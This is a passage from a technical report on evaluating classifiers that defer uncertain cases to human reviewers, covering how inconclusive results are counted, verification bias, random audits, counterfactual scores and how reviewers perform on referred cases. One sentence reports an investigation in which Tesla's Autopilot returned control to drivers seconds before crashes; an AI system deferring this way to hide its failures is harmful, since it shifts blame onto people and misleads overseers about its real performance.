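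They would put only valid results in the 3×2 table and report the invalid ones separately, with their causes. Even invalid results can carry information. In one heart ultrasound study they discuss, for example, calcium made the valve heavier and also affected whether doctors could interpret the image.

Most deferrals, as this report uses the term, are intermediate results. A network that gives a scan a score of 0.55 will normally give it the same score if run again. A blank image or a corrupted file is an uninterpretable result. An evaluator who counts both kinds in one row hides how many cases were hard to classify and how many were technical failures.

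The main statistical defence of excluding inconclusive results treats them as missing data, as Ma and colleagues do. If the missing results would have been right as often as the recorded ones within both the diseased group and the healthy group, excluding them leaves sensitivity and specificity unbiased, even if one group loses more results than the other.

Ma and colleagues simulated this situation for a test with a true sensitivity of 70% and a true specificity of 90%. With 10% of results missing in both groups, excluding them gave estimates within 0.3% of the true values. Intention to diagnose underestimated sensitivity by 12.6% and specificity by 11.9%, relative to the true values. They therefore advise against intention to diagnose unless the assumption about missing results is seriously wrong.

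The assumption is false for a classifier that defers by confidence, because it is designed to defer the cases it is more likely to get wrong. In the running example, the classifier labels 94% of accepted positives correctly, but its forced predictions are correct for only 44% of deferred positives. Its sensitivity at full coverage is 76%. Excluding deferred cases overstates this by about 18 percentage points, and intention to diagnose understates it by 16.

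The assumption may be doubtful for many medical tests too. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, point out that patients with intermediate results may be people whose disease has not fully developed. Excluding them leaves only clear cases, which can inflate accuracy. In the coronary CT data, the model that Ma and colleagues recommend gave almost the same sensitivity and specificity as exclusion, but both methods rest on the same assumption, so their agreement doesn't show that exclusion was right.

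### What each convention rewards

Critics of intention to diagnose usually object that it penalizes useful referrals. In the running example, turning on deferral lowers sensitivity under this convention from 76% to 60%, and specificity from 94.9% to 78.7%. Deferring a case lowers one of these figures if the classifier would have got it right, and changes neither if it would have got it wrong. A developer judged only by these figures should therefore never let the classifier defer, which is perverse if a competent radiologist reads every deferred scan the same afternoon.

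Excluding deferred cases has the opposite fault, since a classifier can improve its figures by deferring hard cases. Suppose the classifier in the example deferred another 1,000 cases, including all 20 positives it now misses and 200 of the 300 positives it now flags. Its accepted-case sensitivity would rise from 93.75% to 100%, but it would flag 100 of the 500 positives instead of 300.

Both complaints are correct, but excluding deferred cases is the more dangerous default. A reader who sees a sensitivity of 100% cannot tell whether the classifier deferred most of the positives, whereas a reader of the intention-to-diagnose figures will at worst underrate a good system. Intention-to-diagnose figures lose this advantage when used to compare two tests, because underrating one test can make the other look better than it is.

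A study of ChatGPT shows how far a comparison can depend on the convention. In *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 whether each of 300 adnexal masses (growths on or near the ovaries) was benign or malignant. In the first version, the model received no images, only an expert's description of the mass's structure, size and blood flow. In the second, it also received the patient's level of CA-125, a blood protein used as a tumor marker. Tissue examination after surgery showed that 155 masses were malignant and 145 benign.

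The comparison included the Simple Rules, a checklist of ultrasound features that point towards or away from cancer. The checklist did not classify 74 masses, 51 of them malignant. ChatGPT gave no clear answer for 27 masses, or 13 when it had the CA-125 level. Soccio and colleagues counted these unclassified cases as errors in their main analysis and excluded them in a second. The last column, calculated here from their counts, treats the unclassified cases as malignant. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity.

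| Method | Unclassified masses | Counted as errors | Excluded | Counted as malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Rules | 74 | 53.5%, 80.7% | 79.8%, 95.9% | 86.5%, 80.7% |
| ChatGPT | 27 | 72.3%, 74.5% | 79.4%, 81.8% | 81.3%, 74.5% |
| ChatGPT with CA-125 | 13 | 73.5%, 75.9% | 76.5%, 79.7% | 77.4%, 75.9% |
| Expert examiner | 0 | 93.5%, 80.7% | 93.5%, 80.7% | 93.5%, 80.7% |

When unclassified masses are counted as errors, ChatGPT has an overall accuracy of 73.3%, compared with 66.7% for the Simple Rules. Excluding those masses reverses the order, with ChatGPT at 80.6% and the Simple Rules at 88.5% (derived). That puts the Simple Rules slightly above the expert's 87.3%, but the expert had to classify all 300 masses and the Simple Rules only 226. It would be fairer to compare them on the masses that every method classified.

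If doctors treated every unclassified mass as a suspected cancer, the Simple Rules would have higher sensitivity and specificity than both versions of ChatGPT. That policy would be reasonable here, since 69% of the masses the Simple Rules left unclassified were malignant. ChatGPT leads in the main analysis largely because it classified more of the masses.

### Matching the convention to what happens next

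How deferred cases are counted should depend on what happens to them. Shinkins and colleagues illustrate this with CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer. Of 747 scans, 5 failed for technical reasons unrelated to disease, and the original researchers reasonably excluded those. Another 111, or 15%, were valid but inconclusive. These patients would still need a rigid cystoscopy, an examination of the bladder with an instrument, just as they would after a positive scan.

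Inconclusive scans should therefore count as positive, which gives a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 83%. Excluding them would give 94% and 100%. The share of positive results that are correct changes most, falling from 99% to 58%. The same convention suits a bank that holds deferred payments, because an honest customer is delayed whether the classifier defers the payment or flags it.

Counting deferred cases as positive doesn't change the share of negative results that are correct, because the same cases are still classified as negative. This probably explains a result in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025), a study of candidates for heart-valve replacement in which 78 of 285 vessels were unreadable. Including those vessels cut the share of positive results that were correct from 56% to 27%, but the share for negative results stayed at 95%.

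Deferred cases should count as negative if the system lets them through before anyone reviews them. A chatbot operator might deliver suspicious messages at once and review them the next day, after an attack has already worked. A sensitivity of 60% is correct for that arrangement, however good the reviewers are.

Intention to diagnose suits a test that has to give an answer by itself, because a deferral leaves the user without one. It also works as a deliberate worst case, and *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography* (2019) uses it that way. Exclusion suits technical failures unrelated to the true class or the likely result. It also suits a description of only the labels given to accepted cases, provided the evaluator reports coverage separately for positives and negatives, here 64% and 81%.

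None of the four describes a system in which a reviewer decides the deferred cases in time. For the running example, they only show that system sensitivity is between 60% and 96%, which corresponds to the earlier range of 20 to 200 missed positives. A later section replaces this range with an estimate.

### What reporting guidelines require

A reader can switch between conventions only if the researchers publish the counts, and many do not. Shinkins and colleagues gathered 22 systematic reviews covering 1,156 accuracy studies and found that only 35% of the studies adequately reported whether there were inconclusive results. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because some reviewers judged more strictly than others. Besides the 3×2 table, Shinkins and colleagues recommend plotting the raw scores separately for people with and without the disease. For a classifier,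 this plot would let readers see how other referral thresholds would change the results.

The main guideline for these studies is STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). Item 15 of its 2015 version requires authors to state how they handled indeterminate results but doesn't prescribe a convention. The EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* lists several options, including ignoring these results, treating them as a separate category, and counting them all as errors (the worst case) or all as correct (the best case). It warns that ignoring them can bias the estimates if they don't occur at random, and notes that some tests have produced them up to 40% of the time.

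STARD-AI, the version for AI studies, adds nothing specific on abstention. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, describe 18 new or modified items on matters such as datasets, the evaluation of the AI system and fairness. *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that maps its contents to the guideline, lists 14 of these as new and four as revised. The item on indeterminate results is not among them. It keeps its 2015 wording as item 19 of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, and no item mentions deferral or coverage.

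Two other items could fill the gap. Item 15c covers the test's cutoffs and result categories, and item 30 calls for a table comparing its results with the truth. Authors who treated "defer" as a result category would have to publish a 3×2 table. But authors could instead treat deferred cases as outside the test and satisfy item 19 with one sentence saying they excluded those cases.

A systematic reviewer may still mark such a study down. The University of Bristol describes QUADAS-3, released in February 2026, as a revised tool for judging the quality of accuracy studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma* (2026), a review of a tissue stain that detects a cancer mutation, used QUADAS-3 and listed the exclusion of equivocal results among its main concerns.

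## Estimating errors that are not observed

For a system in daily use, an evaluator seldom has every true label or every forced prediction, meaning the label the classifier would have given a case it deferred. When the classifier accepts a case, its label is recorded, but often nobody checks it. When it defers a case, the reviewer's decision is close to the true label, but the evaluator may never learn the forced prediction.

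In the running example, the first gap hides the 20 misses among cleared cases, which can be estimated only by finding out the truth about some of those cases. The second gap hides the 100 misses the classifier would have made among deferred cases, and estimating these requires seeing some of its forced predictions.

### Verification bias

People whose scans look normal seldom have a biopsy, so a study limited to patients with biopsies includes most of the abnormal scans and few of the normal ones. Stahlmann and colleagues explain that the resulting partial verification bias makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

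Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of a scan used to screen 500 people for cancer.

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, sensitivity is 50 / 55 = 91% and specificity is 35 / 60 = 58%. The standard correction scales each row up to its full size, as in the last column, which gives a sensitivity of 67 / 117 = 57% and a specificity of 350 / 383 = 91%. Using only the people who had a biopsy therefore greatly overstates the scan's sensitivity and understates its specificity.

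The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were no more likely to have cancer than the rest. This is doubtful if doctors picked the 40 people with normal scans because of their symptoms. The correction is also unstable, because each of the five cancers found among those 40 people counts as ten. If the biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%; with one, 87%; and with none, 100%.

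Cronin and Vickers confirmed this in simulations of 5,000 people, of whom about 10% had a biopsy, mostly those with high test scores. The corrected AUROC estimates were close to the true value of 0.75 on average, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. They also discuss a published study of a cervical cancer test in which one false negative would have lowered the corrected sensitivity from the reported 100% to 70%.

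This problem is especially likely with a classifier that defers uncertain cases. It clears only high-confidence cases, so misses among the cleared cases should be rare, and the correction works worst when misses are rare.

### Random audits of cleared cases

If the evaluator picks the cleared cases to check at random, symptoms and suspicions no longer influence who gets checked, which removes the bias. Misses are still scarce, however. Suppose the evaluator in the running example finds out the truth about 500 of the 7,500 cleared cases. On average the sample contains 1.3 of the 20 misses, and the chance that it contains none is

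(1 − 20 / 7,500)^500 ≈ 26%.

If an audit of 500 cleared cases finds no misses, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.6% for the share of cleared cases that are misses, which still allows about 45 misses. Accepted-case sensitivity could then be as low as 300 / 345 = 87%, although the best estimate from the audit would be 100%. Each miss found in the audit represents 15 among all cleared cases, so finding one would lower the estimate to 95% and finding two would lower it to 91%.

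The evaluator can also start from a target sensitivity. *SemReuse* (2026), which certifies the reuse of stored results in natural-language database queries, first calculates how many positives a system can miss and still meet the target, then how large a clean sample must be to rule out more misses than that. In the running example, which has 300 flagged positives, an accepted-case sensitivity of 90% allows 33 misses, and a clean sample of about 670 cleared cases would be enough.

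With 20 real misses, though, only about one in six samples of that size would contain none of them. The classifier would usually fail the audit even though its true accepted-case sensitivity is 93.75%. A larger audit could allow a few misses, but it would have to cover roughly half of the cleared cases to have a four-in-five chance of certifying the 90% target.

Medical researchers sometimes combine an audit with statistical modeling. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, every child who screened positive for rheumatic heart disease and a random sample of those who screened negative had a full heart ultrasound. The researchers filled in the missing diagnoses by multiple imputation. They drew 70 sets of plausible diagnoses from a model based on the screening result, age, sex, weight and school grade, so that the variation between sets would reflect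 uncertainty about the missing diagnoses.

Audits can also check people's decisions. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an evaluation of clinical AI, 23% of the annotators' judgments met a criterion for referral to a senior reviewer. Senior reviewers also checked a random sample of the rest, and their reviews moved 2% of the sampled judgments across the study's threshold for an invalid or harmful decision.

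### Two systems in use

In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026) studied DAIRET, software that screens retinal photographs at a diabetes clinic in northern Italy. It labels each patient "suspected" or "not suspected", and only suspected patients are meant to see an ophthalmologist. For the study, an ophthalmologist graded the photographs of nearly all patients without seeing the software's output.

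Of 1,051 patients with complete records, the software cleared 780 and flagged 271. The flagged group included all 25 patients whose retinopathy was serious enough for referral, so sensitivity was 100%, with a lower 95% confidence limit of 86.3%.

Another 33 patients had no complete grading, and the software had cleared 15 of them. Sensitivity would fall to 96.2% if one of the 15 had referable disease, 92.6% if two did, 89.3% if three did, and 62.5% if all 15 did. It is very unlikely that all 15 did, since none of the 780 graded patients whom the software cleared had referable disease. But the 15 are not a random sample, and the ophthalmologist had noted retinopathy in two of them without recording its severity, so one or two misses are harder to rule out.

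Fewer than 2% of the cleared patients lacked a grade, but they matter because there were only 25 positives. If the clinic stopped grading the photographs of patients whom the software clears, it could no longer measure sensitivity without an audit.

Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, audited the conversations that an automated check had rated as good. The chatbot, jAImes, answers questions from the German public. After the chatbot's first 129 days, a separate language model rated all 2,035 conversations and recommended some for human review. Reviewers read those and the conversations that users had complained about. They confirmed five critical problems, three of them inadequate responses to people who had expressed suicidal thoughts.

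The language model had rated 1,803 conversations as good. Two neurologists reread a random 100 of these and found critical errors in four, all about medication. In one, the chatbot had recommended an unsuitable drug for dementia in Parkinson's disease. The error rate of 4% has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. Across all 1,803 conversations, this rate would mean about 72 with critical errors, with an interval of 29 to 177 (derived).

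Lange and colleagues warn against adding the five problems to the four, because they come from different sampling frames. The five are all the problems the reviewers confirmed in the conversations sent to them, whereas each of the four represents 18 conversations. The sample also provides little information about the most dangerous kind of failure, a mishandled suicidal crisis. It contained none, but finding none in 100 conversations is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, or about 50 of the conversations rated as good.

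### Sample sizes when positives are rare

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated how many cases people must check for different purposes. Their scanners are language models that read transcripts of AI agents taking benchmark tests and look for flaws in the tests, such as an answer left where the agent can find it.

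| Purpose | Transcripts to check |
|---|---|
| Show that under 5% have a flaw, if a perfect checker finds none | 59 |
| The same, if the checker notices only 80% of flaws | about 75 |
| The same, if the checker notices only 50% of flaws | about 120 |
| Estimate the share with a flaw to within 5 percentage points, if it is under 10% | about 200 |
| Estimate a scanner's sensitivity | enough to include about 100 flawed ones |

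A checker who misses a fifth of the flaws would measure a true rate of 5% as 4%, so ruling out a 5% rate takes a larger sample. Sensitivity takes the most checking to estimate because only positives count towards it. If 10% of transcripts have a flaw, finding 100 flawed ones means checking about 1,000. At the running example's 5% prevalence, it would mean checking about 2,000 cases.

To save work, Mohl and colleagues sampled unevenly, aiming to check 25 transcripts that the scanners had flagged and 25 that they had not flagged in each benchmark. They then weighted each result by the inverse of its chance of selection, which can change the estimate substantially. One scanner, which looked for unclear instructions about the answer format, had flagged 14 of the 20 transcripts in which people confirmed the flaw, an apparent sensitivity of 70% (derived). But the transcripts it had missed represented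 many unchecked ones, so its sensitivity after weighting was only 25%, with a confidence interval of 13% to 51%.

Even that may be too favorable, because the people checking could see the scanners' output and may have been inclined to agree with it. Mohl and colleagues also struggled to reach 100 confirmed positives, despite the uneven sampling.

Weighting can also make a system look better. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) tests a model that searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. The researchers deliberately checked more of the reports that would matter most to the result. The model had found no pregnancy in 28 of the reports they checked, but one of those (3.6%) did involve a pregnant person. After weighting, that report represented 4.9 reports and the other 27 represented 1,477, so the estimated rate was 0.3%. An evaluator can make this correction only if the audit records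 each case's chance of selection.

### Forced predictions that nobody sees

An audit of cleared cases cannot show how the classifier would have labeled the deferred ones. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) defines the counterfactual score as the average score a classifier would get if it could not abstain. If a right label scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the counterfactual score is accuracy at full coverage. In the running example it is 94%, while accuracy on accepted cases is 97.25%.

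The difference matters when someone may have to use the forced predictions, for example when a hospital has no radiologist available or the driver of a self-driving car does not respond. Deferral can also hide failures. Choe and colleagues cite a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that found 16 incidents in which the system returned control to the driver in the last seconds before a crash.

They treat each deferral as a missing score, which lets them use established methods for missing data. These methods require two conditions.

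The first condition is that scores are missing at random. Among cases with the same input, whether the classifier defers must be unrelated to whether its forced prediction is right. Deferred cases can still be harder than accepted ones, as long as the input accounts for the difference. For example, a classifier may defer blurred scans and be wrong about them more often. The condition holds if the test data are independent of the training data, because the classifier has no access to the true label when it defers. It is much weaker than the assumption used to justify excluding inconclusive results, which requires deferred positives to be as easy to classify as accepted ones.

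The second condition, positivity, is that every input has some minimum chance of being accepted. A fixed referral threshold violates it. With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier defers every case with a confidence of 0.85, so the evaluator never sees a prediction for such a case. Two classifiers that differ only in their predictions on deferred cases would leave identical records, so the counterfactual score is unidentifiable, meaning that no amount of data can determine it.

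### Revealing a random few

Choe and colleagues propose that regulators require vendors to reveal a classifier's hidden predictions to evaluators in some agreed share of deferrals. Suppose the classifier in the running example overrides a random 5% of its deferrals and reveals 100 of the 2,000 forced predictions. On average, 19 of these are wrong. Each had a one-in-20 chance of being revealed, so inverse probability weighting counts it 20 times, while each accepted case counts once:

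estimated errors = 220 + 19 × 20 = 600

estimated error rate = 600 / 10,000 = 6%.

Without the weights, the error rate would be (220 + 19) / 8,100 = 2.95%, hardly different from the rate among accepted cases.

The weighted estimate is right on average but imprecise. In about 95% of such samples, it would be between 4.5% and 7.5%. An estimate of would-be misses is less precise, because the 100 revealed predictions contain only about five of them. A sample with three would give an estimate of 60 would-be misses among the deferred cases, and a sample with seven would give 140.

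If an override made the forced prediction final, the classifier would miss about five positives in the example that would otherwise have gone to a reviewer. The evaluator can avoid this by recording the prediction and still sending the case to the reviewer.

A doubly robust estimate reduces the noise by adding a model of which predictions are likely to be wrong. For each case, let m be the model's estimate of the chance of error, p the probability of seeing the prediction, and s the actual result, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The case contributes

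m + (s − m) / p if the evaluator sees the prediction

m if not.

Suppose the model expects 300 errors among the 2,000 deferred cases, which is 80 too few. By chance, the 100 revealed cases are harder than average. The model expects 19 errors among them, and there are 23. Weighting alone would estimate 23 × 20 = 460 errors among the deferred cases. The doubly robust estimate is

300 + (23 − 19) × 20 = 380,

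which is the true number. The model recognized that the revealed cases were hard, so the estimate did not treat them as typical.

The name refers to the estimate's tolerance of errors in m or p. Its bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it stays small if either error is small. When the evaluator sets the override rate at 5%, p is known exactly, and a poor model adds noise but no bias. If the evaluator instead has to estimate p from the classifier's behavior, both m and p can be wrong.

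### Tests of the method

Choe and colleagues simulated this harder situation with two classifiers that tended to abstain near their decision boundaries. On accepted cases, the first classifier was 86% accurate and the second 81%, a difference of 5 percentage points. At full coverage, their accuracies were 86% and 74%, a difference of 12 points. The researchers drew 2,000 cases, computed a 95% confidence interval for the difference at full coverage, and repeated this 1,000 times. About 5% of the intervals should have missed the true difference.

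| How they estimated m and p | Model of errors alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Random forests | 64% | 14% | 5% |
| Combination of several flexible methods | 91% | 3% | 5% |

With the combined methods, the doubly robust intervals were also half as wide as those from weighting alone. With linear models, however, they never contained the true value. A linear model cannot represent a classifier that abstains in a band around its boundary and accepts cases on both sides, so both m and p were wrong, and double robustness gives no protection when both are wrong.

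They also compared classifiers on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, where they knew all the hidden predictions and could check the results. They used the Brier score, adjusted so that higher is better. In one comparison, two systems shared the same underlying classifier but had different random rules for abstaining, so the true difference was zero. The interval for the difference ran from −0.014 to 0.008, which includes zero. In another, the true difference was −0.029, and the interval ran from −0.051 to −0.028, which only just includes it.

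Another comparison used fixed confidence thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5, which violates positivity. The interval still included the true difference of zero, but Choe and colleagues attribute this to the two systems abstaining on similar images and having similar hidden scores on them. The result therefore does not show that the method is reliable with a fixed threshold. Under the random rules, every image had at least a 20% chance of being accepted. A hospital that revealed only 5% of deferrals would need many more cases for the same precision.

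### Whether bad hidden predictions are a good sign

Better hidden predictions raise the counterfactual score but lower the classification quality of Condessa and colleagues, described earlier, which counts a deferral as correct when the classifier's prediction would have been wrong.

Choe and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two classifiers, each given 100 cases. Both are always right on the easy half and defer 80% of the hard half. On the hard half, classifier A would be right 80% of the time and classifier B 60%.

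| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on accepted cases | 58 / 60 = 97% | 56 / 60 = 93% |
| Counterfactual score | 90% | 80% |
| Classification quality | 66% | 72% |

B has the better classification quality only because it is less accurate on the cases it mostly defers. It is never more accurate than A and defers the same cases, so nobody should prefer it to A. Wrong predictions on deferred cases are evidence of a good referral rule when the classifier stays the same, because the rule has picked out more of that classifier's errors, but they are not a merit when the classifiers differ.

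An evaluator who can estimate one of these scores can calculate the other, because their sum depends only on observable quantities. The sum is twice the share of all cases that are accepted and labeled correctly, plus the share deferred. In the running example, 94% + 81.6% = 2 × 77.8% + 20%.

### Logging the forced predictions

This estimation is unnecessary if the evaluator controls the model. Most classifiers compute a score before they apply the referral threshold, so the system can store the forced prediction and confidence score for every deferred case with almost no extra effort. Once reviewers have decided those cases, the evaluator can directly count the positives that the model would have missed, without changing the threshold or overriding any deferrals.

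The log should also record whether the system deferred the case. Choe and colleagues point out that if a vendor hands over only the underlying predictions, evaluators cannot tell how the classifier performs on the cases it tends to defer. If the threshold or the model changes, the log should also record the version in use, or it will mix predictions from different classifiers.

Some systems have no meaningful forced prediction to log, because a classifier trained only to do well on accepted cases may label the rest arbitrarily. Reviewers also make mistakes, so their decisions are an imperfect substitute for the true labels. In the running example, comparing the log with accurate reviews would reveal all 380 wrong forced predictions, but only an audit could find any of the 20 misses among the cleared cases.

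## How people perform on the cases referred to them

Evaluators often estimate reviewers' misses without running the whole system. They collect people's labels and the classifier's labels separately, then use the person's label wherever the classifier would have deferred. This assumes that knowing a classifier deferred a case doesn't change how a person decides it.

### Clinicians told that the model defers

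In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in a pre-registered experiment with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine written cases from a set of 45, all based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Three common causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have any combination of them. For each cause, the clinician judged how likely it was and decided whether to give the standard treatment for it.

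Clinicians judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly split them into two groups. The first group, of 125, saw a model's score for all three causes. The second group, of 134, saw the same scores, except that "the model defers to you" replaced 28 of the 135 scores in the full set of cases. The researchers chose those 28 by checking the model against the true diagnoses, so about nine in ten were wrong. They included a few correct scores because a real deferral rule would make mistakes. Clinicians in the second group first had to confirm that a deferral was not evidence for or against the condition.

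The table covers only the decisions for which the second group saw the deferral message.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False-negative rate, treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False-positive rate, treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False-negative rate, diagnosis | 39% | 44% | 46% |
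| False-positive rate, diagnosis | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to withhold needed treatments and give unneeded ones. Hiding those predictions returned unneeded treatment to its original level, but the false-negative rate stayed at 42%, significantly above the 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this illness.

The extra misses are less certain than they appear from the treatment figures. The pre-registered primary outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which was almost the same with deferral as without AI. Missed diagnoses rose by seven percentage points and false alarms fell by seven, but neither change was statistically significant. If the changes are real, they look more like the result of people being more willing to answer "no" than of worse judgment.

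The cases without AI also always came first, and no group did the last six cases without AI, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference. Comparing the two randomized groups avoids this problem. In that comparison, hiding the wrong predictions cut the false-positive rate for treatment from 55% to 41% but left the false-negative rate about the same.

In an exploratory analysis, the false-negative rate for treatment rose from 30% to 43% among the 181 clinicians who had not used such tools in practice, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. The study was too small to test this difference. The experienced users were also older, more likely to be men, and more likely to be physicians, so something other than experience may explain the difference.

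Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the earlier check. Causes with a visible score may also have come to mind more easily than the one without. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they worked without AI (1.17).

If people missed 31% of the 180 deferred positives in the running example, they would miss about 56, and at 42% they would miss about 76. The extra 20 would equal all the misses among the 8,000 accepted cases. This is only an illustration, because the clinicians read written cases in an online survey and the deferral rule used true diagnoses, which no working system would have. Each patient also had three possible conditions, and the model deferred on only some of them, whereas each case in the running example has a single label. If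 visible scores drew clinicians' attention away from the deferred condition, that effect would not occur in the running example.

### A wildlife study in which the message helped

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) had earlier found that telling people a model had deferred improved their accuracy. The study asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A classifier had deferred all 80 photographs, though the participants did not know this. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both.

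Accuracy was 61.9% with the deferral note alone and 58.4% with no message. The researchers think the note led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. Showing the prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

Several differences in design could explain why the message helped here but not in the hospital study:

- Each photograph needed one yes-or-no answer, so participants never saw predictions for some parts of a case and a deferral for others.
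- Participants knew from the start that a model was involved. The photographs without a message were therefore not a true no-AI condition, and the study mainly compares ways of presenting a deferred case.
- The participants were lay people, who may have had more to gain from looking harder than clinicians did.

Bondi and colleagues also report accuracy without separating misses from false alarms, so a shift from one to the other could have gone unnoticed. In the hospital study, deferral and no AI differed by only one point in diagnostic accuracy but by seven in false-negative rate. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other datasets, tasks or levels of expertise, although the deferral note helped both wildlife experts who tried the survey.

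### Deferred cases are harder for people too

People and classifiers often get the same cases wrong. In the wildlife study, participants who did not see the model's predictions were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had misclassified, about the same as guessing. In the hospital study, unaided clinicians failed to treat 15% of the conditions present when the model was mostly right, and 31% when it was mostly wrong.

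Deferral can still be worthwhile if the classifier's accuracy falls further than the reviewer's on the deferred cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied an AI system that checks whether a chatbot's sentences are true. It was 87.7% accurate on all 1,918 sentences but only 60.5% on the 280 with the lowest confidence, which it would defer. People's majority vote on each sentence was less accurate than the AI overall, at 80.6%, but more accurate on those 280, at 71.3%.

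Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found the opposite on a broader set of questions about expert knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. On the questions where the model GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people were right 28.4% of the time, so sending all those questions to people would have lowered accuracy. In the full test set, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying them.

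In some tasks, there is less overlap between the cases that are hard for AI and those that are hard for people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had online participants judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Within the true statements and within the false ones, the correlation between people's estimates and the AI's was only 0.13 to 0.20, and statements that the AI was sure about were only slightly easier for people.

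### An unfamiliar mix of positives and negatives

Deferral also changes how often a reviewer sees a positive. In the running example, positives make up 9% of the deferred cases, compared with 5% of all cases.

Psychologists have long known that people tend to overlook rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), the effect is hard to reduce and occurs even in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Deferral should therefore help reviewers a little, because it makes positives more common among the cases they see. Positives would still be rare in many settings, since *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence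 effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts prevalence well below 1% in cancer screening and baggage checks.

But rarity does not always lead to more misses. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) describes research in which people became more willing to answer "yes" when targets were rare. The direction of the effect can depend on whether people learn after each decision if they were right. Reviewers of deferred cases may not find out for months, if at all.

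*Too Much of the Same*, cited earlier for its finding that deferral favors the rarer class, also tested how a lopsided deferred set affects people. 226 participants each sorted 150 deferred images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", without feedback. For some participants the two classes were equally common, and for others one class made up 90% of the images. People were less accurate on whichever class was more common. They classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when the classes were balanced, but only 62% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth.

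The researchers compare this to a student who has answered "A" several times in a row and starts to doubt that the next answer is also "A". In the lopsided sets, the longer the run of identical answers, the more likely a participant's next change of answer was to be wrong. This analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is tentative.

In the running example, 91% of the deferred cases are negative. Reviewers might raise more false alarms on such a set, as in the galaxy result, or miss more positives, as in the classic effect of rare targets. The direction is hard to know in advance, so an evaluator should measure both kinds of error on a set with the same mix of positives and negatives that reviewers will receive. A new referral threshold can change that mix, so it may also change how well reviewers perform.

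### Longer readings and longer queues

Deferred cases tend to take longer to review. In the German mammography program that Eisemann and colleagues followed, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on exams that the software tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. They could see the tag, which may have made them read faster. Automatically clearing the exams tagged as normal would remove 57% of the exams but only about 43% of the reading time (derived).

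A hospital that plans its staffing around the average reading time would therefore fall behind. That average was about 51 seconds across all exams (derived). If the reviewers in the running example had time for 2,000 cases at that speed, but each deferred case took 67 seconds, they would leave about 470 unread, close to the backlog of 500 considered earlier.

Many reviewers are already busy. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) cites a study that found the workload of on-call emergency radiologists quadrupled between 2006 and 2020.

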